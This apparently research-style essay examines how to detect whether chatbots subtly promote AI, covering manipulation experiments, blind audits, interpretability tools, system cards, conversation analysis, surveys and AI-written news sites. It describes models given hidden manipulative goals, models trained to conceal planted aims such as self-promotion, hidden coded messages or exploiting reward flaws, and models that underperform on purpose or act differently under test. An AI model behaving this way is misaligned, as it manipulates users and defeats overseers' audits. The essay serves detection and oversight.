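Self-preference is easier to test because the tester often doesn't need a panel. If two copies of a text differ only in the author's name, a fair judge should rate them almost equally. The name may give a little real information, such as a product's record of reliability, but it shouldn't matter much to a judge who has the whole text.

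### How the model behaves in conversation

Conversation tests can show what a model does when someone disagrees with it, which a rating can't. They can measure how often the model attempts a kind of influence (propensity) and how far those attempts change people's beliefs or behaviour (efficacy).

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured both for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, recruited 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with the model for at least five exchanges. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy. For some participants, they told it to use particular manipulative tactics, and for others, they told it not to deceive anyone or make up information.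 A control group read cards that argued for one side.

The model used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its responses when instructed to, and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. The count covered eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency and disparaging other people. Another language model did the counting. The researchers had checked its judgement against people's on 499 responses, all about public policy, so they counted tactics only in the policy conversations.

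More manipulation didn't reliably make the model more persuasive. On public policy, both versions of the model did better than the cards at changing opinions and at getting people to agree to sign a petition, but the two versions didn't differ significantly. On investments, where the model was most persuasive, the instruction to manipulate helped mainly to strengthen views that people already leaned towards. On supplements, the version with only a hidden goal was worse than the cards at strengthening such views.

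The results for individual tactics were also mixed. People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged others or made them doubt their surroundings. These correlations don't show which tactics work. For example, the model may have tried guilt mainly on people who were already resisting. The researchers also didn't correct for the number of correlations they tested, so some could be due to chance.

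A developer needs to measure both manipulative tactics and changes of opinion, because counting tactics doesn't show whether they work, and a change of opinion could come from a good argument. It may also need to test in several countries, because the results for India differed from those for the other two countries in most comparisons. Participants in India were more willing to act or spend money after conversations about policy and health, even though their existing beliefs strengthened less often.

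The study assigned Gemini its goals, so it doesn't show how often Gemini would promote AI on its own initiative. Even the 8.8% was measured while Gemini was trying to win an argument. A test for self-promotion would need to give the model no goal and have it discuss AI subsidies with some people and battery subsidies with others. The developer would then compare how often manipulative tactics appeared on each topic.

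Such a test would need many answers to detect a small difference. Suppose the model used a manipulative tactic in 3% of its answers about AI and 2% of its answers about batteries. A standard calculation shows that the developer would need about 3,800 independent answers on each subject for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Using other models to play the users would make this affordable. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, however, conversations with simulated users contained more manipulation than those with real people. This would matter less if simulation raised both rates equally, which the developer could check with a smaller number of real conversations.

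Earlier tests of propensity didn't need human participants. In *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), one model tries to convince another, which plays a person who starts with little belief in a statement. A third model judges whether each message is an attempt to persuade. The test counts all attempts, successful or not, because an argument that fails with one person may work on someone more vulnerable. DarkBench (2025) is a set of test questions for detecting brand bias, as well as flattery and tactics to keep users talking. The later *DarkPatterns-LLM* (2025) contains 401 examples of manipulative and acceptable answers in seven categories of harm, and is meant to give more detailed scores than a simple pass or fail.

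Tests built around harm could easily miss self-promotion, because a model that steers every student towards machine learning isn't obviously harming any of them. Short conversations can't reveal a user's growing attachment to a model. Akbulut and colleagues list companionship and romance among the settings that still need study.

### Auditors who don't know what they are looking for

In a blind audit, one team trains a model to have a hidden aim, and other teams try to find out what it is. The first team knows the aim, so it can check the others' answers and measure how well their auditing methods work. A developer can then use the best methods on a new model when nobody knows whether it has a hidden aim.

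The best-known audit of this kind is by Marks and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to seek high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Three of the four teams that audited the model discovered this goal. In another exercise that year, auditors who could only talk to the models failed to identify the ones that underperformed on purpose. Human audits are also slow, and a team can't repeat an exercise once it has learned the answer.

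Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent. They planted 14 different behaviours in copies of the same open model, using four combinations of training methods, which produced 56 models. They also trained the models not to confess. Four of the 14 behaviours could contribute to the loop:

- **Self-promotion:** the model summarises information in ways that make it look good.
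- **Opposition to AI regulation:** the model is sceptical of rules for AI when someone asks about a specific law.
- **Emotional bonding:** the model steers conversations so that the user becomes attached to it.
- **Hidden messages:** the model puts coded messages about AI welfare into its output, but only when it appears to be writing training data.

The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. Using only ordinary chat, it made at least one correct guess in 35.5% of attempts. It reliably found self-promotion and emotional bonding, because both showed up in ordinary answers. It found opposition to AI regulation in only 1 of 16 attempts on one version of the model, because that behaviour appears only when someone brings up a specific law.

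A developer therefore can't rule out such opposition with general questions about AI. It has to ask about specific bills.

Standard test scenarios can also misdirect an audit. Some of the agents could read summaries of tests by Petri, an automated auditing tool whose default scenarios mostly involve dramatic misbehaviour such as sabotage. Their success rate was 30.9%, slightly lower than with chat alone. They asked fewer questions of their own, and used many of them to follow up ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. An auditor who expects self-preservation may not notice that a model keeps recommending AI courses.

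Success in these games may not carry over to a real pro-AI bias. An accidental bias should be easier to uncover, because nobody has trained the model to deny it. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that developed gradually, because narrow training leaves clearer traces. A bias absorbed from millions of web pages would have developed very gradually, so it may be harder to find than a planted one.

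The success rates also don't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm, because all 56 models had something to find. An auditor with ten guesses could include "favours AI" every time and still have nine left. A developer deciding whether to delay a release would need to know how often the agent reports this bias in a model that doesn't have it.

### Looking inside the model

A developer can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it calculates while processing text. A tool called a sparse autoencoder breaks these down into patterns that often correspond to recognisable concepts, such as "AI governance". Another tool, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to describe the activations in words.

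Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent both tools and compared them with methods that use only the model's text. In one, prefilling, the tester writes the first words of the model's answer and lets it continue. In another, text completion, the tester gives the model raw text with no chat around it. In the most successful variants, a helper model wrote many different openings. The table shows how often the agent found opposition to AI regulation in the version of the model where it had missed it 15 times out of 16.

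| Extra tool | Needs access to the model's internals? | Successful attempts out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| **None (ordinary chat)** | No | 1 |
| **Sparse autoencoder** | Yes | 8 |
| **Activation oracle** | Yes | 14 |
| **Prefilling with a helper** | No | 15 |
| **Text completion with a helper** | No | 15 |

The sparse autoencoder helped by listing concepts related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy until the bias became clear. The text methods did at least as well here and better on average across all 56 models, where text completion with a helper succeeded in 58.0% of attempts. This helps outside testers, who often can't see a model's internals, although a company may not let them use prefilling or raw text either.

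This version of the model was among the easiest to audit. It had learned its bias from documents describing the behaviour and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. On models that had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training, the average success rate was 22.2%. No tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on those models.

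Internal tools can also produce false evidence. Adjusting models' activations to make them more honest often led them to admit to faults they didn't have. The agent succeeded 22.3% of the time with this tool, compared with 35.5% with chat alone. A confession to promoting AI would therefore be weak evidence of a real bias.

Even an accurate reading might show that a model processes the idea of its own replacement when it argues against a regulation, but not whether the model has a goal of surviving or is imitating fiction. No known study has used these tools to tell the two apart.

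### What companies publish at release

Large AI companies usually publish a system card or model card with each new model, describing the model's abilities and safety test results. Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro included the first results from the manipulation study. Anthropic's cards include tests closer to self-promotion. The 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* has separate sections on self-preference in decisions, other self-serving biases and automated searches for subtle bias.

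Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports a paired test. Models rated transcripts, and the researchers checked whether the ratings rose when they told the models that Claude had written the transcripts. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of part of the card, Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 favoured Claude by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. Haiku 4.5 favoured it more, and Sonnet 4.6 was in between.

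The test can't detect a bias towards AI in general if both transcripts come from AI systems, because the model would favour both equally. A developer could test for this bias by telling the model that a human expert wrote one of them.

The most recent system cards contain related results, but these are easy to overinterpret. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) reports that the model was slightly more even-handed on political questions than its predecessor, Opus 5. A model can be even-handed between left and right and still be biased towards AI, since both sides include people who want to build it faster. Anthropic also tested how well a version of the model with less safety training could run a simulated covert influence campaign. It did better than Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1. The test measures how useful the model would be to a propagandist, not whether it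 would promote AI unasked.

Anthropic's most comprehensive test of behaviour is an automated audit with thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) announced that the model had the best score so far and that outside organisations had tested it before release. Fable 5.2 followed in November. According to Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*, Anthropic said the underlying model did as well as or better than recent versions on most measures of alignment. A good overall score is reassuring about the kinds of misbehaviour in the scenarios, but it reveals little about whether career or policy advice is slanted unless some of the scenarios test for that.

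The choice of grader can also affect the result. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an online critique, points out that most of the evaluators in that card came from the same family of models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. If every Claude model thought slightly too well of AI, a Claude grader would rate a slanted answer as balanced. Using other companies' models as graders would help with favouritism towards Claude, but perhaps not with a pro-AI bias that all the companies' models share. To catch that bias, the developer needs people to grade at least a sample of the answers.

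### From a bias to its cause

Once a developer has found a bias, each method can also help to separate some of the causes in the earlier table of predictions.

| Method | Comparison to make | What it helps to separate |
|---|---|---|
| **Paired questions** | AI in general and the maker's own products, with and without the company's instructions | Training text from deliberate steering |
| **Conversation tests** | Users who like AI and users who dislike it | Approval training from training text |
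| **Blind audits** | Behaviour in ordinary situations and in rare ones, such as writing training data | A hidden aim from a general slant |
| **Internal tools** | Concepts active when the model defends itself and when it tells a story | Imitation of fiction from other causes, though nobody has shown that this works |

The conversation test deserves more attention than it gets. The developer has to look at the two groups' scores separately, because if the model gives them opposite views of AI, the scores could cancel out and average close to zero. In that case, rewarding the model less for pleasing its users should help.

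To detect selection among systems, a developer would have to ask every new model the same paired questions and see whether the excess grows. The developer would also have to keep the questions out of the training data, or later models might learn the expected answers.

A low score is good evidence against an accidental bias, but a hidden goal is harder to rule out, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

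## How could such influence be noticed in public debate?

Tests before release can miss a bias, so it may only show up once the public is using the model. Investigators would then have to show both that opinions or decisions changed and that AI systems caused the change. If support for new data centres rose from 40% to 45% in a year, a survey could detect the rise, but the cause might be chatbots, cheaper electricity, an advertising campaign or a popular politician. A company's records might show that its chatbot praises AI in a million conversations a day, but not whether anyone was convinced.

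### What conversation records can show

AI companies have the most direct evidence, since they can store what their models say to users. Employees can't read millions of private conversations, so Anthropic built a tool called Clio to summarise them (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A language model first describes each conversation in a few words, leaving out private details. The software then groups similar descriptions and discards groups with too few users. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, and another check removes summaries that still contain private information.

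Analysing 100,000 conversations in this way cost about $49. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio identified the general topic with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing.

Grouping conversations can reveal patterns that no single one shows. Anthropic used Clio to find and ban a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. A pro-AI bias in career advice would be the same kind of pattern.

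In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio to study a different kind of influence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for signs that Claude might distort users' beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over their personal decisions. They found a severe risk of distorted beliefs, such as Claude confirming a delusion, in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief.

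In one group of about 50 such conversations, some users came to believe that AI was conscious and that companies were abusing it. Others believed in stalkers or vast financial frauds. Some users cancelled subscriptions, wrote documents or prepared public announcements, but the summary doesn't show which beliefs led to which actions.

These figures don't measure how common pro-AI influence is, because the study didn't look for it. "Biased information" counted as a moderate risk, but Claude Opus 4.5 did the rating, and it would have flagged an inflated salary estimate only if it identified the figure as inflated. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but this is a lenient test, because a rater that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

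The study also shows how hard it is to explain a trend. Among more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with a moderate or severe risk rose, especially after May 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 around that time, but Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to the new models, because it happened over several months, the people who gave ratings may have changed, and users may have become more willing to confide in Claude.

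Complaints are unlikely to reveal the problem either. Users gave conversations with these risks a thumbs-up more often than other conversations, although ratings were lower when users seemed to regret what they had done.

A company could look for pro-AI influence by counting how often Claude or another assistant recommends AI to people who ask about careers or purchases. It could then compare the weeks before and after a model update, since the users and their questions would change little in that time. But chat records would still miss most of the consequences, such as a later vote or university application. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell what a user did months later.

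Outsiders have begun to get some access. In spring 2026 Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and research groups at Stanford and Oxford each study about 250,000 conversations. The groups chose their own questions and could publish results Anthropic might not like, but they saw only categories and percentages. Anthropic warns that a badly worded question can produce misleading categories, and that these errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. The pilot also left out business customers, according to Anthropic, so it couldn't have revealed a bias in, say, a careers service that runs on Claude.

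Wider access would also carry a risk for users. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) argues that Clio's layers of protection are not enough to keep conversations private.

### Giving some users a version without the bias

Unlike records, a randomised comparison can show what users would have believed if the model had answered differently. A company could give half of a group of volunteers its ordinary model and the other half a version with the bias removed, then ask everyone the same questions about AI some weeks later. The two versions would have to be equally helpful and pleasant, or people might think worse of AI because they had used a worse chatbot.

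The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

Here n is the number of people in each group and d is the expected difference between the groups in standard deviations. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The 2 accounts for uncertainty in both groups' averages.

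Kalla's eight-week experiment provides two realistic values of d. A company would need about 122 people in each group to detect an effect as large as that of his open conversation (0.36), and about 13,600 in each group to detect one as small as that of his covert arguments (0.034).

The company needs fewer people if it also asks for their opinions beforehand. Most of the variation in the final answers comes from disagreements that existed from the start, and adjusting for people's earlier answers removes much of it. If r is the correlation between a person's earlier and later answers, the number of people needed is multiplied by (1 − r²).

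| Correlation between earlier and later answers (r) | People per group for d = 0.36 | People per group for d = 0.034 |
|---|---|---|
| **No adjustment** | 122 | 13,600 |
| **0.5** | 91 | 10,200 |
| **0.8** | 44 | 4,900 |
| **0.9** | 24 | 2,600 |

Random error in people's answers limits how high r can be. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 1,500 people answered three questions about a policy before talking to a chatbot and three afterwards. The reliability of the combined answers was 0.90 before and 0.92 after, where 1 would mean no random error. With scales like these, r would be at most about √(0.90 × 0.92) = 0.91, even if nobody changed their mind. Over several weeks, r would be lower because people's opinions also change.

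A large AI company could easily find a few thousand volunteers, but would have more trouble making sure they encounter the bias. If only a tenth of them ask about careers, an effect of 0.36 among those people averages out to 0.036 across the whole group, and the company needs about 12,100 people per group instead of 122. It could avoid needing the larger sample by assigning people to a version only when they first ask about careers, but it would then miss any influence in conversations about other subjects.

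Trials lasting several weeks are feasible, as Kalla's showed. But in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, participants received daily reminders to talk to ChatGPT. A trial of pro-AI bias should omit such reminders, because they would make people use the chatbot more than usual.

If people with the ordinary model persuade friends who have the other version, the difference between the groups shrinks and the trial underestimates the influence. Assigning whole towns to one version would reduce this problem, but people in the same town tend to have similar opinions, so each extra person adds less information. With 1,000 participants per town, and 1% of the variation in opinion due to differences between towns, the trial would need about 11 times as many people (1 + 999 × 0.01). For the smaller effect, that is about 150,000 per group before any adjustment for earlier opinions.

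### What surveys can and can't detect

Surveys track the opinions of the whole public, which have become more hostile to AI. Polls show growing concern about AI's effects on jobs, education and the environment, according to *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). The Pew Research Center found that 58% of American adults were concerned that the government wouldn't go far enough in regulating AI. By late October, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that a backlash in both parties had led the industry's political committees to change tactics.

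Growing distrust of AI doesn't rule out that models are winning people over, because we don't know what opinion would have been without them. If news about jobs and electricity bills lowered support for AI by 10 points while chatbots raised it by 2, a survey would show a fall of 8 points, and no one would notice the chatbots' influence.

Distrust of AI doesn't prove that models have influenced anyone. Some people may be reacting against chatbots that praise AI too much, and others may have become worried because a chatbot described AI's dangers. In a survey, both groups would look the same as people reacting to the news.

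People can also distrust AI and still pay for it. In the same Pew research, 62% of adults said they interacted with AI at least several times a week. If the loop depends mainly on customers' money, it could continue while opinion of AI gets worse.

Ordinary surveys are too small to detect slight changes. A survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Researchers would need to survey about 39,000 people each time to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point change, which is about the effect of Kalla's covert chatbot on a yes-or-no question.

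A better survey would question the same people repeatedly and record which chatbots they use. Comparing users with non-users only once would be misleading, because people who like AI are more likely to use it. Researchers could wait for one company to update its model, then compare how opinions change among its users and a rival's. If support for AI rises from 50% to 54% among the company's users and from 48% to 50% among the rival's, the extra 2 points might come from the update. This works only if the two groups' opinions would have changed by the same amount without the update.

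### Coordinated accounts and AI-written posts

Researchers without access to private chats can study public posts. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) warns of groups of AI agents that work toward a shared goal under many invented identities, with little human supervision. Each agent has a stable character and memory, varies what it writes and adapts to people's responses.

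Older detection methods look for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent, such as by posting the same text at the same time. A swarm can avoid this by giving each account its own style and schedule. Real campaigners, however, often post in sudden bursts that can look coordinated. In a 2025 draft of the article, Schroeder and colleagues suggested also watching for many accounts changing position together, but a major news story could cause the same shift.

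A pro-AI bias in a popular chatbot could also mislead analysts who use these methods. Thousands of strangers who asked the same model for help with a post might publish similar arguments without anyone organising them. An analyst who noticed the similarity might look for an operator when there was none.

Software that detects AI writing doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a detector correctly flags 90% of AI-written posts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If AI wrote 100 of 10,000 posts, the detector would flag 90 AI posts and 99 human ones, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. If AI wrote 24% of the posts, about 97% of the flags would be correct. But when so many people use AI to write, a flag is weak evidence that a post belongs to a campaign.

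Detectors are better at estimating how much AI writing there is overall, because researchers can correct for known error rates:

AI-written share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the first example, the detector flags 1.89% of posts, so the estimate is (1.89% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%), which correctly gives 1%. But the formula is sensitive to mistakes about the error rates. If the true false-alarm rate were 1.5%, the same flags would mean AI had written only about 0.4% of the posts.

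The number of posts is also a poor measure of influence. Schroeder and colleagues note that during a Russian operation on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the material, and researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout.

AI companies can see which customers requested suspicious text, and some publish reports on covert campaigns that used their models. These reports, like Anthropic's search for spam accounts, concern customers who misuse a model, so they wouldn't reveal a model that gives slanted answers to people using it legitimately.

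### People promote AI too

If researchers detect a surge of pro-AI messages, people rather than AI systems may be responsible for it. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), probably runs the best-funded pro-AI campaign in the United States. When the PAC launched in August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that it would help counter the case for regulation made by researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Its funders include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The Los Angeles Times reported that the PAC planned to spend up to $125 million on advertisements for the 2026 elections. These would address subjects such as immigration and the economy, and might not mention AI.

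*Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One advertisement said that a Democrat in Utah had "fought back against MAGA", Donald Trump's political movement, while another praised a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Advertisements like these could help elect politicians who favour looser rules for AI without changing anyone's opinion of AI, so a survey of attitudes to AI would not detect their effect.

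The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the midterms. Not all of that money supports looser rules. One donor, Anthropic, pledged $20 million to a group that supports stricter oversight.

Other campaigns look more like spontaneous support. Build American AI, a non-profit that receives money from Leading the Future, claimed more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* reports that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements to collect sign-ups, about a dollar per supporter. The supporters may be sincere, but their sign-ups don't show that they organised themselves.

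Build American AI also paid influencers, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, which summarises a WIRED investigation. Marketing agencies allegedly offered thousands of dollars per video. In the suggested scripts, influencers talked about AI and China while cooking or looking after children. Some posts were labelled as advertisements but didn't make clear who had paid for them.

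In November 2026, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably been paid to share mostly pro-industry articles. The evidence came from their links, which passed through a tracking site used by the marketing company Urban Legend. Many of the final addresses also named the company as the source of the visitor. Urban Legend declined to comment. Many of the campaigns attacked OpenAI and Anthropic as "woke", so someone who searched only for praise of leading AI companies would have missed them.

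The case that most resembles self-propagating persuasion involved a news site called The Wire by Acutus. A reporter named Michael Chen emailed Encode, an advocacy group, for comment on an AI bill in Tennessee. In *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston concluded that Chen was a bot and that the site used AI to write articles attacking critics of the AI industry. According to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026), Johnston also found code for a form that a person would fill in to generate an article. So AI wrote almost all of the articles, but a person probably chose their topics.

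It is less clear who that person worked for. Tom's Hardware reports that the site's articles had been shared on X only four times, and that about half of this attention came from the president of a public relations firm. One of the firm's clients is a consulting company whose chief executive co-founded Leading the Future. Landymore calls the links to OpenAI circumstantial in *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*. Both OpenAI and Leading the Future have distanced themselves from the site.

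Accounts of who directs even an openly political organisation can conflict. In Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, a spokesman for the super PAC says that its two leaders make all the decisions and that it has never received money from OpenAI. But Leamer, of Build American AI, had said that "the corporate funders all have a say".

### A model's tendency or a person's instruction?

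As with the pleas to keep GPT-4o, the best evidence of who is responsible is the conversation in which the model wrote the text. If a customer asked for a neutral summary of a bill and got an argument against it, the slant probably came from the model or from instructions the customer couldn't see. But usually only the customer and the AI company have a record of the conversation.

Without it, investigators can try to reproduce the text. They could ask the same model for 100 neutral articles on the Tennessee bill and compare them with those on the site. If about half of the test articles oppose the bill but 95% of the published ones do, someone probably requested the slant or chose which articles to publish. If the test articles are just as one-sided, the model's tendency alone could explain the site's bias, although the publisher might have wanted it too.

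Other differences can help to separate campaigns, sincere supporters and a model's own tendency:

| Evidence | Organised campaign | Sincere supporters | Model's own tendency |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When do the messages start and stop?** | With funding, a bill or an election | With news, or a change to a product they use | When a company releases or updates the model |
| **Where do they appear?** | Among the audiences that the sponsor wants to reach | Mostly among people who care about the issue | In private chats too, including on subjects that no sponsor cares about |
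| **What connects the people who post them?** | Payments, scripts or tracking links | Friendships and online communities | Use of the same model |
| **How does the model answer a neutral question?** | It need not be slanted | It need not be slanted | With the same slant |

The last of the Urban Legend campaigns that Model Republic found ended on 10 November, a week after the midterms, as we might expect of a political campaign. If a model's tendency had been the cause, the influence would have continued after the election. But not knowing who sponsored a campaign is weak evidence that a model is responsible, because some political groups don't have to name their donors.

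A campaign can also create a tendency in a model through its training data. Schroeder and colleagues describe the "Pravda" network, a set of pro-Kremlin websites that seems designed to get its articles into the training data of language models. It repeats the same articles across hundreds of web addresses and has few human readers. A pro-AI campaign could try to do the same. The articles on the Acutus site might influence a later model even though hardly anyone shared them, but nobody has shown that this has happened. If it did, the model would favour AI without being instructed to, though the original cause would still be a human campaign.

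To estimate how much of a change in public opinion comes from chatbots, researchers would need to combine several kinds of evidence. Suppose conversation records and a survey of users showed that 10% of adults had asked a chatbot about AI policy, and a randomised trial showed that its bias had raised their support for AI by 2 points. Average support among all adults would then rise by 0.2 points. If surveys showed a total rise of 5 points, the chatbot's direct effect would account for 4% of it. Word of mouth with a reproduction number of 0.3 would increase the chatbot's total effect to only about 0.3 points. No known study has combined these measurements for opinions about AI.

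## Who is obliged to look for it?

Probably nobody is required to check whether a chatbot slightly favours AI. The main company policies and the European Union's AI law deal mostly with influence that is severe, deliberate or deceptive, and a mild preference for AI in ordinary answers may not be any of these. AI companies have recently given outside evaluators more access, but no known evaluation under these arrangements tests for pro-AI bias.

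### Why a company might not look

The company that makes a chatbot is best placed to find a pro-AI bias in it, because the company has both the model and the records of its conversations. But the company may earn more by leaving the bias alone. Suppose it discovers that its assistant recommends paid AI tools too often, and that correcting this would cost it 50,000 subscriptions at $20 a month, or $12 million a year. If the company did nothing, outsiders might never find out.

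This conflict of interest is strongest when a model favours its own maker, because praise for AI in general also helps the maker's rivals. But those rivals have little reason to expose general praise, since they benefit from it too.

Companies also have reasons to look. Businesses that build a careers service on a model want accurate salary figures, and a scandal about a rigged chatbot could cost far more than $12 million. Anthropic already tests whether Claude favours itself. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes Anthropic's aim for Claude to treat opposing political views with equal depth and quality, and the company could apply the same standard to arguments for and against a pause in AI development. But when testing is voluntary, a company can leave out any test it expects to fail.

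### What the companies' own rules cover

Google has the most explicit rule on manipulation, which it added in September 2025, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets thresholds of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm. If a model reaches one, Google must judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing the model. The manipulation threshold applies to a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", if severe harm could reasonably result.

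A mild preference for AI would probably fall short of that threshold. If a chatbot's career advice made each of 10 million students 0.5 percentage points more likely to choose an AI course, about 50,000 of them would choose differently, but the effect on each student would be far from substantial. The framework also classes manipulation as misuse, meaning harm by "threat actors" who exploit a model, and an accidental bias involves no such actor.

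Google calls the threshold exploratory and recommends only moderate security for models that reach it, partly because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. This reasoning makes sense for a propaganda campaign that journalists can expose, but less for a bias nobody has noticed. For some other dangers, including biological weapons, Google has added a lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe. A similar tier for manipulation would come closer to covering a mild bias. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the company for relying on its own judgement with little external accountability.

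OpenAI moved in the opposite direction. Its original framework tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories, but its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has only three and omits persuasion. The company explained that it already "prohibits the use of our products to manipulate political views" in its Model Spec, the rules for how its models should behave. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes this explanation in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, strongly objected to the change. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue.

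The removal probably made little difference to a mild pro-AI bias. The original framework graded each risk from "low" to "critical", and a slight slant in career advice would probably have scored "low", meaning that it was not yet a significant problem. The ban on political manipulation doesn't cover such a slant either, because a student who asks for career advice isn't using the product to manipulate anyone.

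Anthropic's rules come closest to describing the problem. *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, covers Claude's ordinary behaviour as well as severe harm. It tells Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments, and not to exploit psychological weaknesses. Claude may consider whether its own conduct could harm Anthropic, but otherwise it should give the company's interests no special weight when it advises people. It also warns that because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them towards its own views could have an outsized effect on society.

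Claude could treat Anthropic like its rivals and still recommend AI to every student. Anthropic's constitution for Claude guides its training but doesn't oblige Anthropic to measure the result. Anthropic argues that publishing the constitution lets people tell which behaviours are "intended versus unintended". A slant towards AI would count as unintended, but people could only make that judgement after someone had found the slant. The Integrity Institute's *Claude’s AI Constitution Series* objects that Claude has a professional's discretion but isn't held accountable like one, since there is no licence to revoke and nobody bears the consequences of a bad decision.

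### What European law covers

The European Union's AI Act has prohibited some kinds of manipulation since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques. The ban applies only if the technique seriously distorts people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

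The ban applies whether distorting behaviour is the aim of the technique or only its effect, so a company can't escape it just by showing that it didn't intend the distortion. But an accidental preference for AI is hard to describe as a purposeful technique, and true statements with a slanted emphasis may not count as deceptive. The harm is also difficult to prove. A student who chose the wrong degree might have suffered significant harm, but would have to show that the chatbot's advice caused the choice.

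The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more promising. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter must assess four risks, one of which is harmful manipulation. The code covers persuasion as well as deception, and it is concerned with effects on large populations. A pro-AI bias that reaches millions of people fits that part of the description. However, the code describes the distortion of beliefs as strategic, which suggests that someone is pursuing a goal. Whether an accidental bias counts would depend on how broadly regulators interpret "strategic".

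### Would a label help?

Governments could also require companies to label AI-written text. Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work* reports an experiment, published in *PNAS Nexus*, in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about policies such as importing medicines and paying college athletes. The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. They told one group that an expert AI system had written the argument, told another that a human policy expert had, and told the third nothing about the author.

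Support for the policies rose by nearly 10 percentage points on average, and the label made no meaningful difference. More than 90% of the people who saw a label believed it, so people ignoring the label can't explain the result. The AI label also didn't clearly change how accurate people thought the argument was or whether they intended to share it, so it would probably do little to slow the argument's spread.

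A label would be even less useful inside a chatbot, because users already know they are talking to an AI. However, they may not know that the company could profit from the advice. A notice beside a career recommendation could disclose this, much as a financial adviser discloses a commission. The *PNAS Nexus* experiment didn't test such a notice, and none of the policies that Qazinform lists would have given the AI an obvious stake in the answer. People might be more sceptical when the AI has one. But a notice beside every answer about AI would also cast doubt on accurate advice.

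### Outsiders inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Later that month, both companies signed a White House accord that included a voluntary pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports.

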